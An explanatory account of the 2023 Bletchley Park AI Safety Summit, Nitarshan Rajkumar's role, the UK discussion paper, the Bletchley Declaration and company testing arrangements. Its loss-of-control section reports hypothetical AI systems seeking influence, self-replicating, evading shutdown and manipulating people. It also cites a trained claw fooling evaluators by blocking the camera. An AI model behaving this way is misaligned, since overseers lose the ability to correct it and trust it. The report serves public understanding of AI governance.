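# Nitarshan Rajkumar and the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

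## What was the Bletchley Park summit, and what was Rajkumar's part in it?

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The UK government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Senior representatives of 28 countries and nine international organisations took part, according to *Scaling the summit*, an account by FCDO Services, a government agency whose staff volunteered at the event. On the first day the governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk and cooperation.

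Nitarshan Rajkumar is an AI researcher who was then Senior Policy Adviser to Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. His published biographies credit him with co-creating the summit. But few official documents mention him, and the most informative of these are about a related project, the government team that tests AI models.

### Why the UK called a summit

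British policy on AI in 2022 was light-touch. Ministers had asked existing regulators to oversee how people used AI, and had left the development of the underlying models alone. ChatGPT's release late that year strengthened doubts about whether this was enough, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 history of UK AI regulation from the research organisation GovAI.

In May 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies, in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that after some discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the visitors by asking about the risks. He wanted to know why they had signed a declaration that ranked the danger of AI with pandemics and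 nuclear war. He invited them to a summit the UK was planning for November and got them to promise early access to their models. He announced the summit in June. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records that he wanted the UK to become "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented Sunak in the preparations, explained the summit's timing to MPs a week afterwards, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had taken 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment reliably produced more capable models, but neither governments nor developers could predict what a given model would be able to do. By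 default, a very wide range of people would then be able to use it. The government therefore wanted to have the conversation before the next generation of models came out.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in February 2023, prepared the summit's papers. It included a new team for studying advanced AI, at first called the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. In June the government refocused the team on safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to lead it. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT no longer exists. In July 2026, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, its functions were divided among other departments and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office.

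### Objectives, scope and guests

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, listed five objectives:

- a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them
- a process for continuing international cooperation, with support for national and international frameworks
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
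- subjects for joint research, such as how to evaluate what models can do and how to develop new standards
- a demonstration that safe development would allow people around the world to use AI for good

The same document defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and that equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day. The definition is relative, with no threshold of computing power or test performance, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 drops out of the category as newer ones overtake it. The government acknowledged that it still had work to do on locating the frontier. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the meaning of the term had been contentious before the summit process began. The term was also spreading in industry, where OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had formed the Frontier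 Model Forum.

The organisers identified two kinds of risk within this field: misuse, where AI helps someone carry out, say, a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where advanced systems might not act in line with human values and intentions. Some narrow AI systems, which perform a single task or a small set of tasks, were also in scope if they had dangerous capabilities. The government expected other international bodies and domestic policy to deal with misinformation, bias and the automation of jobs. However, Clifford told MPs that the agenda also had sessions on integrating AI into society, including bias and discrimination, and that he regarded unacceptable bias as a safety risk.

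The organisers planned for only about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. For everyone else, there were four official events in October with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, noted in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that those who came to Bletchley included US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Elon Musk.

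China's invitation was the most disputed, and it shaped the timetable. All the countries took part in the first day's discussions. On the second day the meeting split in two. Donelan chaired a session for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, who agreed to commission a scientific report on AI safety. Sunak chaired a session on testing models, for AI companies and countries with close security ties to the UK. Clifford denied that China had refused to join Sunak's session. He said the organisers had decided early on not to include it, partly because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets.

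### Who organised it

Sunak decided to hold the summit, and he and Donelan chaired it. Donelan opened the formal preparations in early September and met civil society groups. Clifford and Jonathan Black, the Prime Minister's two representatives, held the discussions with other countries and the leading AI companies. Clifford's post was temporary and ended the week after the summit.

Hogarth's Taskforce supplied technical evidence and opened the summit with demonstrations of what AI models could do, as Hogarth (2024) recalled in its third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*.

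Henry de Zoete was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. His official biography, the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading the country's AI strategy, including the summit and the founding of the AI Safety Institute. He is now the institute's director. Less prominent officials also worked on the summit. The OECD's *Oliver Jones* records that Jones did so as a private secretary in Downing Street. Several people can therefore fairly claim a share in creating the summit, and Rajkumar's claim to have co-created it does not conflict with de Zoete's claim to have led it.

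### Rajkumar's career

Rajkumar came to government from research. After working as a software engineer in San Francisco, he took a master's degree at the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI research institute in the same city. *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, his page on a Cambridge laboratory's website, lists the subjects he worked on in Montréal: how well theory predicts a trained model's performance on new data, how to make reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) need less data, and how to measure the capabilities of large language models. The last is close to what the Taskforce later set out to do. He then began a PhD at Cambridge on how deep learning works, especially at large scale, and noted an interest in policy for the responsible development of artificial general intelligence.

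The sources do not quite agree on how long Rajkumar worked in government. In a September 2023 progress report, Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had paused his PhD to join DSIT that April (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), about sixteen months before he announced his departure in August 2024. But Rajkumar himself wrote of two years in the civil service, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, which reported the announcement, says he advised "the tech department and its predecessor" for that long. He may have done some work for the predecessor before joining DSIT. Either way, he was in post before Sunak met the company heads in May 2023.

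Rajkumar was a civil servant rather than a special adviser, which is the better-known post. A special adviser is a minister's personal, political appointee and normally leaves when the minister does. Civil servants must be politically impartial and serve whichever government is in office. In an advisory post, they give the minister expert advice, help turn decisions into policy and comment on drafts, but the minister makes the decisions. De Zoete has held both kinds of post. He was a special adviser in the Department for Education and was later appointed to a civil service role at DSIT (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*).

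Since leaving, Rajkumar has returned to his PhD. The biography on the *Nitarshan Rajkumar* page of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at Oxford, also lists him as a visiting fellow there. The page is undated but uses the AI Security Institute's new name, so it dates from February 2025 or later. He was also a vice-chair for the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and his name is on the title page of the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

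### The evidence for Rajkumar's role

The phrase "co-created the AI Safety Summit" appears in the Oxford biography and in SCAI's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* (2025), a contributor's note for a conference in Singapore. Their descriptions of his government work are nearly identical. People usually supply such notes themselves, so both probably come from a single statement by Rajkumar.

Rajkumar appears to have published only one first-hand account of the work, a leaving statement of a few lines that he posted on X in August 2024. In it he described "two years spent creating" the AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Summit and the AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers public supercomputing power. He did not mention drafting any documents or joining any negotiations. UKTN called him "a leading figure behind the AI Safety Summit" without attributing the judgement to anyone.

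The same report carried tributes from Clifford and Hogarth. Clifford wrote that "few people deserve more credit than Nitarshan" for the growth of the government's own capacity in AI over the previous 18 months, and called him an incredibly capable and dedicated civil servant. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar "did an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen". Neither mentioned the summit, although it had been Clifford's job. Clifford may have had it in mind, since it fell within those 18 months. People outside government also tend to connect Rajkumar with the institute. For example, a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the European code, introduced him as the institute's co-founder.

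Hogarth's two progress reports are better evidence than the farewell tributes, which are customarily generous, because he wrote the reports during the work and gave particulars. When he arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience in the field. "This lone researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce report, adding that Donelan had recruited Rajkumar and that he had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" to invest in frontier AI safety. In the February 2024 report, Hogarth recalled that he and Rajkumar, whom he described as Donelan's adviser, were hiring for the Taskforce together in July 2023. This is the most specific task that anyone has publicly attributed to Rajkumar, and it concerns the Taskforce rather than the summit.

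The summit's papers cannot settle the matter, because British government documents are normally issued in the name of a department or the whole government. Ministers answer to Parliament for them, while officials stay in the background so that they can advise candidly and later serve a different government. The Chair's Summary, for example, is issued as a statement by the United Kingdom. Diplomatic discretion also limits the public record. When MPs asked Clifford which points had been hardest to agree, he described broad themes but declined to discuss the content of the negotiations. Rajkumar may therefore have contributed to a summit paper that does not name him.

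Hogarth credits Rajkumar by name with recruiting for the Taskforce, advising Donelan and playing a large part in founding the AI Safety Institute. The claim that Rajkumar helped create the summit rests mainly on his own word. It is credible because he was the department's only specialist in the months when the summit took shape, and he advised the minister who would co-chair it. The discussion paper on AI risk, the request that companies publish their safety policies, and the UK's work on the text of the Declaration can be attributed only to DSIT or to the government.

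It is reasonable to guess that Rajkumar, as the minister's technical adviser, read and commented on some of these papers. The case that he wrote them is weaker for papers published closer to November, because he soon had many expert colleagues. Hogarth measured the team by its members' combined years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from Rajkumar's three in June to more than 50 by early September and 150 by November. DSIT published the discussion paper in October, when any of these researchers could have worked on it.

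## What did the discussion paper say, and what did governments agree?

DSIT published the UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI* (2023), a week before the summit to give participants a shared account of the technology and its dangers. The publication date on its web page is 25 October, and Sunak launched it with a speech the next day. The Bletchley Declaration shares much of the paper's vocabulary but is far less specific about the dangers.

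### The paper's status and reviewers

The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) concludes that AI risk needs further research. The subtitle on the PDF's cover is "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk", and the introduction acknowledges that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks". It is therefore a case for research rather than a balanced survey of AI. DSIT stated that the paper was not government policy.

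The paper lists no authors but names eight outside reviewers. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for work on deep learning; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI; and Paul Christiano, who has spent years working on how to keep advanced AI systems under control. The other five were Alexander Babuta, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid and Irene Solaiman. The reviewers only commented on the text, and DSIT noted that the paper did not represent their views.

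Two more reports came out with the paper. One, by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023), covered the future risks of frontier AI and drew on work with more than 50 experts between April and September. The other covered the security risks of generative AI up to 2025. Its sources included intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called publishing such material a "highly unusual step".

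### Why DSIT expected rapid progress

The UK government's *Frontier AI* starts its argument with how companies build large language models. In pre-training, which uses most of the computing power, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge collection of texts and learns from its mistakes. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on smaller, selected datasets to improve it at particular tasks or shape its behaviour. In 2023 the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, and DSIT expected the cost to reach hundreds of millions or even billions.

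AI progress had come from computing power, data and algorithms. The computing power used to train AI systems had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, mostly because developers spent more money on it. Training data was growing by more than 50% a year. Each year, better algorithms were roughly halving the computing power needed for a given result. DSIT thought an obstacle to any one of the three was unlikely to stop progress as a whole.

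Researchers had also discovered "scaling laws", formulas that use the amount of computing power and data put into a model to predict how well it will guess the next word. Average scores on broad tests of ability rose fairly predictably too. But nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a larger model would gain. Some seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size, though researchers disagreed about how to interpret these cases.

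Users could get more out of a finished model with better prompts, with tools such as web browsers, or with "scaffolds", programs that make a model plan a task and carry it out step by step. These methods cost little compared with pre-training, so many people could use them. A test before release might therefore underestimate what the model could later do.

DSIT was more cautious about the period after 2030, when developers might run short of money and good data. In a footnote, it assumed that the computing power for GPT-4 cost $50 million and that spending would triple every year for seven years. It put the cost of one training run at the end of that period at $150 billion, although those assumptions give about $109 billion. DSIT also cited surveys in which the median researcher saw a greater than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. It noted that critics had faulted the surveys, which had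 response rates of 17% to 20%, and that many researchers did not expect such systems within twenty years.

### Risk factors, societal harms and misuse

Weak safety testing was one of several conditions that made all the risks worse. Developers specify how a model learns rather than how it behaves, and they cannot interpret the hundreds of billions of numbers that result. Researchers studying the inner workings of models had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy versions. The alternative was to test a model on sample inputs, but no set of samples could cover every situation it would meet. Neither method had established standards.

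Poor incentives were another problem. Like a polluter, an AI company does not bear the full cost of the harm it causes to the rest of society, so it has too little reason to prevent that harm. Competition makes this worse, because a company that adopts strict safety measures may fall behind one that does not.

DSIT also discussed how companies release models. A company that offers access over the internet can monitor its users and withdraw the service. If it publishes the whole model, other people can keep it permanently and cheaply remove its safety features. However, DSIT regarded such open release as essential for innovation and wider research, including on safety.

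The societal harms in the paper were false or misleading content, disruption to jobs, and bias. A model can learn prejudice from its training texts. Removing race or sex from the data usually does not help, because the model can infer them from names and addresses.

DSIT covered the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. It expected AI to make cyberattacks faster and more numerous, but did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more overall. It was also unsure how much AI added to the danger from biological weapons. Models could give instructions for laboratory work, but researchers had not yet studied whether they helped more than an ordinary web search.

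### Loss of control

People might lose control of AI in two ways: by handing it over, or because AI systems took it.

People could hand over control to AI even if no system is hostile. Because algorithms were cheaper than people or at least as effective, organisations already used some that did unintended harm, such as medical software that recommended incorrect prescriptions. As AI improves, the economic and competitive pressure to use it grows. People also trust it too much. In a Deloitte survey that DSIT cited, 43% of users of generative AI believed its output was always factually correct. Once the economy depends on AI, taking back control becomes costly, and it may be risky if the systems have changed their surroundings in ways nobody understands. Society could then develop in ways that harm its long-term interests without any developer intending it.

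An AI system can take control only if it is disposed to act in ways that reduce human control and is capable of succeeding despite people's countermeasures.

A person, such as a terrorist or someone who believes that AI should succeed humanity, could create the disposition deliberately, for example by giving a system the goal of preserving itself. The disposition could also arise by accident. Developers cannot fully express a complex goal in code, so they teach it indirectly, often through people's judgements of a system's behaviour, and the system may learn something else. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train an AI to grasp a ball. It learned to place its claw between the ball and the camera, which made the evaluators think it had succeeded. In theory, an advanced system that consistently pursued an unintended goal might try to reduce human control without being told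 to, because many goals are easier to achieve with more influence and less interference.

DSIT found early signs of the necessary capabilities:

- **Manipulation.** In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side. They were considerably more likely to agree with that side afterwards. Other researchers found that models could keep up a lie in simple games, and that larger models lied more persuasively.
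- **Cyberattacks.** A system that could break into computers might obtain money, computing power or access to critical infrastructure.
- **Autonomous replication.** A system that could copy itself, adapt and survive online would be much harder to control. No system could do this in 2023, but agents could perform some of the relevant tasks.

Even these capabilities would lead to catastrophe only if AI had or gained control over something important, such as military or financial systems. Researchers had directly measured weak forms of some of these capabilities, but the case that advanced systems would be disposed to use them relied on small laboratory examples and the theoretical argument about goals.

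DSIT reported disagreement at nearly every step, and called catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It cited a critical article co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, which argued that talk of human extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. On the other side, it cited Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the public statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio had also reviewed the paper. DSIT gave no probability and concluded that the risks needed more research however likely they were. Sunak went further in his speech, placing loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and saying it was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now".

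### The paper three years later

The paper's description of AI agents is out of date. DSIT wrote in 2023 that agents struggled with most tasks because they "often get stuck in loops", could not correct themselves or failed at crucial steps. It cited tests in which agents based on GPT-4 and Claude could not reliably list the top ten BBC news articles. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner reported, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, that Claude had converted about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

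DSIT also wrote that people still did most AI research, but that automation might speed it up significantly and leave less time to prepare for the risks. This has started to happen in at least one leading company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research had probably caused most of the speed-up. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt.

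The statement about replication is harder to check against such evidence. To survive online, an agent would need to obtain computing power, copy its model weights and evade attempts to shut it down. Completing a long programming project demonstrates only some of the skills this would take.

### Who agreed the Declaration, and is it binding?

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the UK, and the European Union. O'Keeffe counted 27 countries in *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023). Henshall counted 29 in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023), which is correct only if the EU counts as a country. New Zealand joined in October 2024, and its technology minister, Collins, called the Declaration "an important international agreement" in *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI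 Safety*.

Ministers told Parliament that 28 governments had "signed" the Bletchley Declaration, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The published text lists the countries represented but has no signatures.

The Declaration creates no legal duties. O'Keeffe described it as voluntary, and another law firm's note, Charles Russell Speechlys' *Deciphering the Bletchley Declaration and White House Executive Order*, called it non-binding. The governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", but do not promise any specific act that a court or another government could enforce. The Declaration may have influenced the law indirectly. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the negotiators of a later Council of Europe treaty on AI took inspiration from several political declarations, including this one. The UK, the EU and the US have signed that treaty.

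### What the governments agreed

The governments recognised that the most significant capabilities of frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They did not define "catastrophic" or estimate how likely such harm was. They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI's potential to amplify disinformation. They also called it urgent to address everyday problems such as bias and threats to privacy.

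The governments' agenda for frontier AI had two parts. The first was to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, and keep that understanding up to date as AI improved. They agreed to support an international research network for this purpose. The second was "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", which left each government free to make its own rules. As part of this work, they wanted more openness from companies, better methods for testing safety, and more expertise in the public sector.

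The governments agreed that developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, including by testing them, but only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangers.

This flexibility probably made agreement easier. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times in a short text. The governments endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach, which suited the UK, but also allowed for official categories of risk, which suited the EU. Before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"* that the European Commission wanted any agreement to fit its AI legislation.

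The Declaration sets no level of computing power or capability at which a government or company must act. It has no deadlines, apart from an expectation that the governments would meet again in 2024, and it assigns no organisation to check progress. It does not mention military AI, open release or a pause in development.

### How the wording changed

Milligan and Deutsch saw a draft dated 16 October, nine days before DSIT published the discussion paper. The final text is milder in several places:

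| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| How control might be lost | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
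| Systems that carry special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The draft's description of how control might be lost is almost identical to one in DSIT's discussion paper, which described systems that "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". In the final text, the problem could be an ordinary failure to follow instructions. Nobody has said publicly which government asked for the change. The UK seems to have remained comfortable with the stronger language, since its announcement of the agreement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still used the draft's phrase "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous".

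The paper and the Declaration also both define frontier AI by whether models "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models", and both connect the risks to the difficulty of predicting what models can do. The Declaration's three areas of special concern correspond to the paper's three kinds of misuse. But the Declaration omits DSIT's discussion of competition between companies, the concentration of market power and the disagreement among experts.

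These similarities do not prove that the paper shaped the Declaration. The UK was responsible for the paper and circulated the draft Declaration, so officials may have used the same language in both. The definition of frontier AI, for example, came from the government's earlier introduction to the summit, which DSIT cited in the paper. Ministers told Parliament that the paper had informed the discussions at Bletchley, but did not say it was a source for the Declaration.

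### China's signature

China's agreement attracted the most attention because the United States had tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China two weeks earlier. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had criticised him for inviting China. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session. Henshall reported that Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, a researcher at a US think tank, thought the remark about rights referred to the chip restrictions. The Chinese delegation also asked for developing countries to have more say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. China could pursue all these aims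 while supporting the Declaration, which did not restrict open release and contained a promise to include developing countries.

News reports conflicted on whether China took part in the second day. Reuters reported that China's representatives were not included in that day's talks, but The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's science ministry said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting. Both accounts could be true if Wu attended Donelan's session for all the countries but not Sunak's smaller one. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, noted that no one publicly acknowledged Wu's presence at the time.

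Experts disagreed about how much China's support meant. Drexel thought cooperation unlikely, because the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI. He added that US diplomats often complained that China put its wider rivalry with America ahead of common interests such as climate change. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was more hopeful. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite their poor relations, though that treaty was legally binding.

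## What did companies agree to publish and to let governments test?

The Bletchley Declaration only encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans. The UK also asked the leading companies for a written account of how they managed risk and for access to new models so that officials could test them before release. The companies agreed to both, although no British law required either.

### The request for safety policies

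In September 2023 Donelan, the minister Rajkumar advised, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. The request covered nine areas:

- responsible capability scaling: a framework for managing risk as models become more capable
- model evaluations and red teaming: tests of what a model can do, including attempts by experts to misuse it
- model reporting and information sharing: telling governments and users about models and their risks
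- security controls: protecting AI systems from theft, especially the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model
- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities: a way for outsiders to report flaws
- identifiers of AI-generated material: watermarks and other signs that content came from AI
- research on the risks posed by AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse of a model after its release
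- data input controls and audits: checking training data for material that could give a model dangerous abilities

Many of the companies had already made voluntary commitments in July on six of the areas, from evaluations to research. DSIT added capability scaling, misuse and data.

DSIT published a guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), to help readers judge the replies. It set out practices that some companies already followed or that researchers had proposed. DSIT called the guide a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and did not require them to adopt any of it.

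### How responsible capability scaling works

Under responsible capability scaling, a company decides in advance how much danger it will accept from a model and what it will do if the model exceeds that limit. DSIT divided the process into seven practices and used cyberattacks as one of its examples.

The company first assesses the risk that a planned model will help attackers. It does this before training as well as before release, because someone could steal a dangerous model that the company never meant to release. The evidence includes test results, experience with earlier models and expert forecasts.

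The company then sets a risk threshold. For instance, it might decide not to release a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. That is too vague to apply, so the company also specifies which test results would count as crossing the threshold. Ideally, different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. DSIT also suggested setting a lower "buffer" threshold, so that the company would act before a model reached the dangerous level.

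For each threshold, the company commits to safeguards, such as tighter security, and then assesses the remaining risk. The right safeguards depend on how the company plans to use the model. Because a company cannot recall published weights, DSIT advised starting with small or reversible releases.

If a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company pauses training or restricts access to the model. DSIT recommended that companies prepare for this, for example by warning customers that they might lose access. The remaining practices are sharing details of the process with governments and other AI companies, and making named people accountable, with outside checks.

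The tests were the weak point because they could not detect every risk, as the discussion paper had also noted. DSIT therefore advised companies to consider other evidence, such as unexpected behaviour. That is sensible, but it leaves more to the judgement of a company with a commercial interest in going ahead.

### The replies and their scores

Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their policies on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A seventh company, Inflection, was a late addition and appears on the page where the government collected the replies and in the ministerial statement of 9 November.

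Within days, a group of 15 researchers and policy experts, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, had scored the first six replies against the 42 practices in DSIT's guide. A company received two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people scored or checked each item. The percentages are shares of the maximum 84 points.

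| Company | Score | Notable strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Only company with a published capability scaling policy | Discussed users' data but not training data in general |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Dedicated team handles requests to use data for research | Capability scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Security | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished capability scaling policy |
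| OpenAI | 74% | Safety research | Capability scaling policy unfinished |
| Amazon | 58% | Physical security of data centres | Little on sharing information with governments |
| Meta | 48% | Research on AI risks | Security of model weights and monitoring of misuse |

Meta's low marks for security and monitoring partly reflect its support for open release.

No company invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, such as by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers thought might be too vague.

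The scores measure how well each document matched DSIT's list and are weak evidence of what the companies did. The reviewers described the list as the government's "best practice", but DSIT had said in its press release that best practices for frontier AI did not yet exist. The reviewers also weighted every practice equally, so readiness to pause counted as much as publishing research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans, was harsher. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares wrote after a quick reading that none of the policies was close to adequate. He would have given every company an F, but ranked them in much the same order, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second, and Amazon and Meta last. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely,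 found little in them to compare. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, but Gray questioned whether the difference mattered. He thought a meaningful judgement would have to draw on the companies' track records. Soares wanted governments to set up independent risk assessments, which DSIT had not included among the nine areas.

### What happened to the policies

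At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish responsible capability scaling policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by that December, including all six that replied to Donelan on 27 October. At least eight of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitment were therefore missing from the list. In 2024, METR had found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company must act.

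The governments at Seoul agreed that, without suitable safeguards, models should not have certain capabilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight. They left the exact thresholds for later.

The European Union went further by linking company policies to law. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, on which Rajkumar was a vice-chair, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

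A company can still weaken a policy it wrote for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had scored highest in 2023, removed its pledge to pause.

### Negotiating access to the models

Officials had been working on the second request, for access to models, since the spring. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to it in Downing Street in May 2023, and in June Sunak announced that they would give the UK "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". According to TIME, officials had negotiated this wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details.

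They had to decide where the models would run. The government could study a model's inner workings and ask it about classified subjects if it had the model weights on its own secure computers. With only a connection to a company's computers, it could do little more than send questions and read the answers, and the company might be able to see both.

The government asked the companies for their models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would encourage others to ask. They had also spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They also concluded that good relations with the companies mattered more than winning the argument, since the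 tests depended on their cooperation.

Some researchers worried that a company that could see the tests might adjust its model to pass them. TIME described a compromise in which the companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified information. They asked about harmless substitutes instead, assuming that a model that could give expert help with a substitute could also help with its dangerous equivalent.

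DSIT's more ambitious October guide recommended that companies give outside testers enough time, let them train the model further, and provide versions without safety features, since users might bypass those features. But it accepted that testers should not download a model unless they could keep it secure.

### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the government published its plans for it on 2 November, Donelan (2023) told a parliamentary committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The Frontier AI Taskforce's research team became the core of the institute, a permanent organisation that would test advanced AI, carry out safety research and share information. The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind agreed to work with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

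*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for the institute, set four priorities for testing: misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The Taskforce had started with £100 million. The government planned to keep funding the institute at its 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute still needed it.

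DSIT said that the institute was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release models. The companies had promised to give the Taskforce access, but the government committed only to "seek" the same access for the Taskforce's successor, the institute.

### The testing statement of 2 November

On the summit's second day, Sunak's smaller session produced a statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names these participants:

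- Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union
- Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI

China is not on the list, and neither is any Chinese company. India, which had agreed the Declaration the day before, is also absent.

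The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. Developers remained responsible for their own testing. Governments planned to invest in testing, share results where this was safe, and work towards common standards.

Each government was mainly responsible for making sure that outsiders tested models "developed within their countries", working with other governments where appropriate. Most of the companies were American, so this wording gave the United States the central role. The UK could test American models only if the companies, and perhaps the US government, cooperated.

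Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. A week later, ministers said that companies had committed to work with the institute on pre-deployment testing, according to the UK Parliament record. The published statement is weaker. It does not mention access to models, and no company promises in it to submit a particular model or to delay a release if a test goes badly. The companies may have made firmer promises in private.

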